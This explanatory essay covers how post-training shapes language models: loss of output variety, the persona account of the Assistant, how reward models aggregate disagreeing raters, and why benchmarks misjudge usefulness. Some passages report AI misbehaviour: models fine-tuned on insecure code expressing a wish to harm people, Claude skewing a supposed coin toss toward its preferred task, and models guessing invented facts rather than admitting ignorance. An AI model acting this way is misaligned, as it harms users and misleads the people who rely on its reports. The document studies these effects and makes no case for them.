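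In practice this training can also favour one correct method over others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the checkable-reward stage of the Instruct version removed 37% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. The formula, which predicts no such narrowing among correct answers, doesn't apply here because Olmo 3's developers used no penalty at this stage. Without a penalty, any mix of correct answers earns the full reward, and training most strongly reinforces the methods a model already uses most.

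In the same tests, the base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the fully trained Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers. But given 16 attempts at each problem, every model, including the base model, found a correct answer to at least 94% of them. So on these easy problems, post-training mainly made correct answers more consistent. This may not hold for harder problems, which the base model might never solve.

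### One character in place of many writers

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as selecting one character, the Assistant, from the huge number that a base model can write as, and then refining it. To predict text by and about many different people, a base model has to learn how they think and write, which is why it can write as so many characters. In the earlier mixture equation, post-training puts nearly all the weight on one kind of writer. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, say that the idea is not original to them and that they aim to name it and gather the evidence.

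Some of the best evidence that training changes what kind of character is answering comes from unexpected side effects. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. A change in character explains this better than a bad programming habit alone, since someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is probably malicious. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared even though the code was essentially the same, which fits this explanation because writing bad code on request suggests only obedience.

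Researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was strong when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern increased the harmful behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. In other models, researchers found a direction in the internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. In the base versions of these models, the same direction appeared to represent helpful human characters.

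Other evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that the model draws on human characters. But most writing on the subject uses that phrase, so a model with no stable character might produce it too.

Whether a model responds as the Assistant also depends on the format of the conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally set off a user's turn, it continued them as part of a data file for a programming notebook. It had evidently kept the base model's tendency to continue a document.

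A different experiment suggests that post-training does more than choose a character, because the Assistant's preferences also affected words that were supposedly the user's. In a user's message, a coin toss was about to decide whether the Assistant would get a task it tended to prefer or a harmful one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to supply the result. It assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over many versions of this test, the base model was typically close to even.

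Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. On one view, the underlying model has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant, while on the opposite view it is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character. They expect that much more post-training could teach models behaviour that doesn't come from any character, but they saw no sign of their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. These disagreements matter a great deal for safety but less for usefulness, because on every view the novice and the expert are talking to the same Assistant.

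A deployed assistant's reply is therefore closer to a sample of how one knowledgeable and polite professional might respond to a stranger than to a sample of how anyone might respond. The program still draws tokens at random, and most of the model's information about the world comes from text by many people. The reply still isn't chosen for the reader unless the product supplies some information about them.

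### Loss of variety

The tendency of trained models to give nearly the same answer each time is known as mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* started much of the debate. When asked for a random number, davinci chose fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, strongly favoured 97. The post at first blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. It had trained the model to imitate answers that people had written or rated highly. This left open which part of post-training was responsible.

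The changes are clearer in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Two versions of the model were trained on demonstrations, then comparisons, then checkable rewards. The RL-Zero versions were trained only on checkable rewards. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

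| Version | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Checkable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitating demonstrations alone removed most of the Think version's variety. Its demonstrations came from only two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. This probably explains part of the difference between them, though the comparison is imperfect because the developers started the Instruct version from a copy of Think. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but it also changed less. Its variants solved only 49% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, about the same as the base model.

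Some of the loss of variety is good, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer kinds of wrong answer. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A language model judge preferred stories from the Think and Instruct versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories had become much more alike. Their vocabulary became more varied while their content became more similar, so a reader who noticed only the wording could miss the change.

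Raters may add to the problem by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and found that the more typical answer, as judged by a base model's probabilities, tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Equal correctness doesn't mean equal quality, so some of those answers may simply have been clearer. But if raters do have this bias, its effect follows from the formula. Adding $\alpha\log p_0(y)$ to the reward gives

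$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

which has the same effect on the old probabilities as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$ and the raters like all three explanations of inflation equally, the result matches a temperature of 0.5, which raised the technical answer from 50% to 66%. The most common answer wins because it is common, even though nobody thinks it is better.

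### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another company's assistant may not bring much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, the answers one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

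Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the high similarity within each model but argue that it is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a length and a style, so they score highly even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Measured against pairs with different ideas, the convergence is real but much smaller than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

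Neither study compared the models with people, which is the more serious gap. In the original study's responses, 90% of the metaphors for time used a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, and perhaps most would if asked, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The *Artificial Hivemind* figures are also weak evidence of the effect of human feedback, since Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open. The comparison of Olmo 3 with its own base model is better evidence.

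### When users want a spread of answers

A user who reads only one answer to a question can't see how much the model's answers vary. A narrow range of answers is welcome for many tasks. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that trained models produce efficient code more often, and few programmers would prefer a random choice among slower programs.

Brainstorming is different, because ten versions of one idea are hardly more useful than a single version. Jiang and colleagues classed 15% of their open-ended requests as brainstorming. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* describes users on a "search quest", who need to see many distinct options before they know enough to choose. It finds that existing methods start producing repetitive options long before users reach that point.

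Simulated surveys also need variety, because they should reproduce the full spread of opinion. A researcher may ask a model to play hundreds of respondents and count their answers. If 60% of the real population supports a policy but the model answers "support" every time, the simulated survey will show unanimous support.

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple remedy called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that a trained model still gives its most typical response, but the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. Models tended to answer California or Texas when asked repeatedly to name a US state. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the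 method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. In a simulated conversation about giving to charity, it also brought donations closer to the amounts that people gave.

The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for many answers at once. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, just asking covered 93% of the possible answers, and adding probabilities reduced this to 87%. With a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92% to 94%. Most of the benefit seems to come from requesting several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

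Rewording a request for a single answer does less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fully restore lost variety. They tested this by stopping the Think version from reasoning before it answered, which didn't help. They didn't try asking for several answers at once, so their result doesn't contradict the success of that method.

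A list can also help when the model doesn't know who is asking. A user could request explanations of inflation for three kinds of reader and keep the one that fits, though this means some extra reading. Verbalized Sampling is less dependable for surveys because the spread of answers it recovers is roughly that of the training documents, which may not match the population's.

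## Whose preferences does a model serve when users disagree?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so when raters disagree, the score matches some raters' preferences better than others'. In standard training, the answers that win the most comparisons get the highest scores. An answer that many people slightly prefer can therefore score higher than one that fewer people badly need, even though no developer chose that outcome.

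### How much people disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something people around them disagree on.

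Participants disagreed about which model was best. In a sample matched to the US census, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. Rankings also depended on who rated the models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

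Disagreement between people explains only part of the 45% figure, because a person's choice also depends on the topic and on what each model happened to write that time. But people still preferred different answers within sets of effectively identical prompts, such as those from seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

Participants agreed much more about general principles, although people who all want a helpful answer can still disagree about which answer is helpful. Before the conversations, most said it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100.

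Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. A panel of 100 men tended to choose a model that the US sample as a whole liked less than the one chosen by a representative panel of 100. A panel of 100 white participants did slightly better than a representative panel for the whole sample, but left non-white participants worse off.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values. One might emphasise tradition, another reason and social change, and the third a balance between them.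 The fourth was a model's default answer. In every country people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but many individuals clearly leaned one way or the other.

When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy. Only 41% of the people surveyed had preferences within the range the models covered. The other 59% may still find the models' answers useful, because the researchers designed the choices to bring out differences in values, which may not matter to someone who wants a hotel recommendation.

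The survey's more important lesson is that developers can learn a preference from comparisons only if the answers differ on it. If all the answers are technical, a novice's choice can't reveal a preference for a plain one. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary samples from a model included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four answers together, representing diverse values, raised this to 60%. Fine-tuning models to favour a particular set of values worked well with the deliberately varied answers but had little effect with ordinary samples. The researchers used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can measure how much people disagree.

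### Why the answer with the most wins gets the highest score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's preference but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is, their purpose, their passing mistakes and the instructions they were following. A chatbot's reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to combine all these influences into one score.

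They prove that standard training combines them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against the others on average. With $n$ possible answers, the Borda count of answer $a$ is

$$B(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b P(a\succ b),$$

where $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$, and an answer counts as tying with itself.

The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite, that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. It assumes nothing about why people disagree. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, because the data are limited and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another.

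Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores fit the data best when every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}}=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ when it faces each other answer once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. If the prediction were too low, raising $r(a)$ would improve the fit. If $a$ scored no higher than $b$, the scores would predict that $a$ does no better than $b$ against any opponent, so $a$ would have no more predicted wins than $b$. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, if $a$ has more wins than $b$ in the data, it must also have the higher score.

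Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see other information. Training on this feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

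The inflation example works the same way. Suppose novices and experts always choose the answer with the higher utility for them. Novices, who make up 60% of users, rank the answers plain, mixed, technical. Experts rank them in reverse.

| Contest | Novices choose | Experts choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain against mixed | Plain | Mixed | Plain wins 60% |
| Plain against technical | Plain | Technical | Plain wins 60% |
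| Mixed against technical | Mixed | Technical | Mixed wins 60% |

The plain answer wins 60% of the time on average across its two contests, the mixed answer 50% and the technical answer 40%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which predict that the plain answer beats the mixed one 57% of the time and the technical one 63%. Both predictions are slightly wrong, but they average to the correct 60%.

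Training a model to maximise this score pushes it towards the plain answer, even though that answer has an average utility of 0.58 and the mixed answer would give 0.80. The plain answer gives each novice 0.1 more utility than the mixed answer would, and each expert 0.7 less.

Under a Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the experts claimed to prefer the mixed answer to the technical one, the mixed answer would beat the technical one in every comparison and have the highest average, 70%. The experts would then get an answer with a utility of 0.8 for them, up from 0.1. The lie would also raise the average utility of all users, but novices could cancel its effect by claiming to prefer the technical answer to the mixed one. If both groups lied, the comparisons would poorly reflect what users want.

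### What choices reveal about strength of preference

When people always choose the answer they prefer, their choices show the order of their preferences but not the strength. Suppose the mixed answer were worth only 0.2 to both groups instead of 0.8. Novices would still rank it below the plain answer and above the technical one, and experts would still rank it between the other two, so every comparison would come out the same way. But the plain answer would now have the highest average utility, at 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the technical answer and 0.20 for the mixed one. No method that learns only from these comparisons can distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the ranking by average utility.

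Less consistent choices can contain more information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model, in which a number $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the two answers' utilities. When $\beta$ is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, they more reliably choose the answer with higher utility. At $\beta\approx4.6$, a user picks a useless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time.

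With $\beta=4.6$, standard training no longer makes the wrong choice in the inflation example. Novices prefer the plain answer to the mixed one by only 0.1, so they pick it just 61% of the time. Experts prefer the mixed answer to the plain one by 0.7 and pick it 96% of the time. Across all users, the mixed answer beats the plain answer 62% of the time and the technical answer 70% of the time, which gives it the highest Borda count. The plain answer overtakes it only when $\beta$ is above about 17, where novices choose plain over mixed about 85% of the time.

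The version with error-free choices is therefore an extreme case. But this solution works only if people choose less consistently when less is at stake. Raters who strictly follow a written rule, such as always marking down an undefined term, will choose consistently even when the difference matters little to a user.

### The worst possible loss

Fitting a single set of scores to many people's choices produces what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, whose utilities best explain the pooled comparisons but may not match those of any real person. They measure how much average utility can be lost by serving this user with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility. In the inflation example with error-free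 choices, the ratio is $0.80/0.58\approx1.38$.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

if there are enough possible answers. This is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large, and about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. For instance, suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. At $\beta=4.6$, the minority chooses the special answer over any other 99% of the time, but the majority chooses against it only 61% of the time. These tendencies cancel, so in any comparison the two answers are equally likely to be chosen. The special answer is worth 0.19 on average and each of the others about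 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special. With a long list of answers, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

The loss arises because the probability curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability away from 50% only about four times as far. For the same reason, distortion gets worse as people become more consistent, since their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

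RLHF can do worse than this minimum. The bounds below are approximate for large $\beta$. The limit in the last column restricts how far training may move the model from its starting point.

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $\beta/2$ | At least $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | Between $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no bound |
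| Nash learning from human feedback | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

Developers normally limit how far the model moves, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so the last column matters most. The exponential result comes from an example with three answers. Most users love answer C, find A slightly useful and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and A and B almost always lose to it. B's few wins, which come from its supporters, are enough to put its score above A's. But the starting model hardly ever produces C, and the limit prevents training from making C common. Training therefore favors B over A, even though B is useless to nearly everyone. The loss can be unbounded when the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently.

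The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the model tends to give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, concentrates on this mismatch. It analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme reward scores. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) explains that this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$ when both answers in every comparison come independently from the starting model. That matches Nash learning up to a constant factor. The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about where the compared answers come from. Community Alignment deliberately includes answers that models rarely give, which reveal preferences that ordinary samples would miss but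 also increase the mismatch.

A worst-case bound doesn't show how much utility users typically lose. The populations in the proofs are chosen to defeat the method, and at $\beta=4.6$ standard training finds the best single answer to the inflation question. Nor does a better bound show that one method will beat another on real users. The results also depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on comparing utilities between people. And since distortion concerns only the average, a method with a distortion of 1 could still leave a minority with nothing. (The bounds without a limit also apply to public leaderboards that rank models by pooling visitors' votes.)

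### Better ways to combine comparisons

One response is to make the disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless, without telling the reward model which instruction applied. The prompt and answer could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The lower figure showed that the scores also depended on information the reward model lacked, in this case the instruction each rater had followed.

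The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of their range, a cautious approach that penalises answers some raters would score badly. They tested it on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the best cautious version, which was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. Without the caution, the new method preferred the harmful answer for 30% to 32% of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model. In the inflation example, caution would favour the mixed answer if the model had learned the true utilities, because neither group dislikes that answer. But the method still learns from comparisons, so it can't recover how strongly people prefer an answer when the comparisons don't record it.

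Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, suggest a smaller change. Their method predicts only which answer in each pair wins more often, whereas standard training tries to match how often each answer wins. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, so the method recovers the right ranking. In a simulation with model-generated personas based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the researchers hadn't made the personas' utilities symmetric.

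The symmetry assumption excludes some of the most worrying cases. Aouad and colleagues describe one such case, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the strengths of these preferences are 1 and 10, the first option still wins 51% of comparisons, although choosing it lowers average utility. The standard method and theirs would both pick the wrong option here, because both follow the majority. Their method would also choose the plain explanation of inflation if everyone's choices were error-free.

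Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Even the mix with the highest average utility can't beat it, which is why Nash learning's guarantee holds for any set of comparison pairs and any limit on how far the model may move. In theory, this is an advantage over RLHF. In the inflation example, though, Nash learning chooses the same answer as RLHF. The plain answer beats both others if choices are error-free, and the mixed answer beats both at $\beta=4.6$.

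A more direct solution is to ask people how strongly they prefer each answer. If people could report their utilities accurately, fitting the scores to those numbers would give each answer its average utility, and the mixed answer would score highest even if everyone were perfectly consistent. PRISM's sliders were a step in this direction, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

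### What only information about the user can add

All the methods above give everyone who sends the same prompt the same answer, or an answer drawn from the same random mix. The best of them could reach an average of 0.80 in the inflation example. A model given each user's type could reach 0.94 by giving novices the plain answer and experts the technical one. Developers cannot close this gap of 0.14 by improving how they combine comparisons.

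In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended Nash learning to use such information. Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns which mix of answers to give a user in any combination of them. As the number of comparisons grows, it guarantees every group on the list a distortion of at most about $\beta/2$, measured against the best single mix for that group. It still needs only one comparison per user, and the amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, though small groups need more data. When the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is permitted to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

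They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Each person contributed one simulated comparison to the training. Averaged over many runs, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which pools everyone's comparisons. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so by this measure ordinary Nash learning was worse than no training for the group it served least well, even though it raised the average for everyone.

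A second test was closer to the inflation example. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people with different ages, education and preferred writing styles. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with the new method and 1.36 with ordinary Nash learning. These ratings are one model's predictions of what such people would like, and their actual preferences may differ. In both tests, the researchers looked at some of the data when choosing the groups, and neither test involved training a language model.

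The guarantee covers only groups listed in advance, and the system must know which group a user belongs to. If group membership does not help predict what people want, the method can do no better than pooled training in the worst case.

Rough information may not help either. Suppose a system guesses whether a user is a novice or an expert and is right 80% of the time for both types. The mixed answer is still best whichever type the system guesses, because a wrong guess would serve the user so badly. At 90% accuracy, acting on the guess is better, but experts get most of the benefit.

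| What the system knows | What it gives | Novices | Experts | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, error-free comparisons | Plain answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Average utilities | Mixed answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average utilities, and the user's type with 80% accuracy | Mixed answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average utilities, and the user's type with 90% accuracy | Plain or technical answer | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
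| Average utilities, and the user's type for certain | Plain or technical answer | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The figure of 0.94 is a ceiling for these three answers and two types of user. Real users differ in many more ways, and the same person can need different things at different times. An economist who wants to explain inflation to a ten-year-old needs the plain answer, but a system that relied on the economist's profile would give the technical one.

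## Why can a model score well on benchmarks and still not be useful?

A model could give more useful answers if it had information about who was asking, but most benchmarks would not give it a higher score for this, because they grade answers to a question against the same key, whoever is asking.

### Two different averages

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items. The model gives answer $y_i$ to item $i$, and a scoring rule $s$ compares this with the key $k_i$, usually returning 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The model's score is

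$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(y_i,k_i).$$

Usefulness can also be written as an average, but over situations. A situation has a user $u$, a goal $g$ and a context $c$, which covers things like the time available. If $y$ is the answer the model gives in that situation, its usefulness is

$$V=\sum_{u,g,c}w(u,g,c)\,U(y;u,g,c),$$

where $U$ is the answer's utility for that user and $w$ is the weight of the situation, which reflects how often it comes up. For one person, only that person's own situations have any weight.

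The two averages can differ for four reasons. The benchmark's items may not resemble what people ask for, and its scoring rule may rank answers differently from $U$. Each item has the same weight, $1/N$, however rare the task is in practice. Finally, the score doesn't depend on the user, so an answer that suits one user but not another gets the same score for both.

For example, a test that graded only accuracy would give the plain, mixed and technical explanations of inflation the same score, and adding a thousand questions graded the same way would not distinguish them.

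A benchmark can favor the less useful of two models just because its mix of tasks differs from the user's. Suppose model A does well on 90% of factual questions and 60% of drafting requests, while model B does well on 80% of both. On a benchmark with 80 factual items and 20 drafting items, A scores 84 and B scores 80. But a user whose requests are 80% drafting and 20% factual would get good answers to 80% of them from B and 66% from A.

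### What people ask for

While developing InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of the mismatch between benchmark tasks and users' requests. They trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with an instruction attached to each task. Using prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters then compared each model's outputs with those of a baseline, a GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4% of the time, but the FLAN model only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

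The customers' requests explain much of this. Generating text made up 45.6% of their prompts and brainstorming another 11.2%. Only 3.5% were for classification and 2.6% for closed question answering, where the answer is in a supplied text. Even with open questions, classification and question answering came to about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark easily. They also think it is hard for such datasets to match the variety of what real users type.

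InstructGPT had an advantage because its training prompts came mostly from the same service as the test prompts. The comparison therefore shows only that FLAN and T0 prepared a model for different tasks, not that they were poor collections.

Raters liked InstructGPT's answers more after reinforcement learning, but its scores at first fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, without making raters like the answers less.

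More recent usage data show a similar mismatch. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used an Anthropic dataset that matches more than four million Claude.ai prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use. Miller and Tang sorted these tasks by hand into six kinds of help, then looked for benchmarks that tested each kind, starting with those that AI companies report when they release a model.

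| Kind of help | Share of use within the top 100 tasks | Benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Several that companies report |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None in wide use |
| Generation | 25.5% | Two, after a wider search |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Several that companies report |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Two that companies report |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | None in wide use |

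The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several kinds of help. Fixing faulty software, for example, counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work. The most striking gap is in reviewing work, such as checking an email for tone or finding mistakes in someone's homework. It was the second most common kind of help, but no widely used benchmark tested it explicitly.

These figures classify one company's customers by job task, so we can learn little from them about private use. They may also overstate the share of programmers, who Miller and Tang suspect send more prompts in a row than other workers. The categories differ from OpenAI's, so we can't compare the two sets of figures to see how use has changed since 2022. Together, they do suggest that a benchmark whose mix of tasks suits one service might not suit another.

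A benchmark can also cover a task in name while testing only a small part of it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. Users describe what they want a model for, and the tool finds the closest items. When the request was to write a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. The gap was smaller in creative writing, with 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction.

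The judge's rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with those of ten human specialists, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a simple keyword search showed the same pattern, which suggests that the gaps are in the benchmarks, not the search tool. A programmer who works in Go would learn little from a high "coding" score.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even when a benchmark sets the right tasks, its scoring can favour answers users don't want. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that standard tests help this behaviour persist because they give no credit for admitting ignorance.

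Let $p$ be the chance that a model's best guess is right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess is worth $p$ on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Guessing pays whenever $p$ is above zero. Now take a user who gains 1 from a correct answer and loses $L$ from a wrong one. For this user the guess is worth

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 on the test. If an error costs the user 1, the same guess is worth $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, and they would be better off hearing that the model didn't know.

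This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one model responds "I don't know", and the other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Cost of an error | Total for the cautious model | Total for the guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as on the test) | 70 | 76 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 9 | 70 | −140 |

The first row suits someone solving a crossword, who loses almost nothing from a wrong suggestion because it won't fit the grid. The last row might suit someone checking the dose of a medicine. The two models are the same in every row, and only the user's situation changes.

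Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$. Substituting that penalty for $L$ shows that answering raises the expected score exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A mistake loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does in real life, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. Stating the threshold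 at least makes the marking clear, and one model could do best at every threshold. People seldom state a threshold in ordinary conversation, though, so the model would still have to judge how much an error would harm them.

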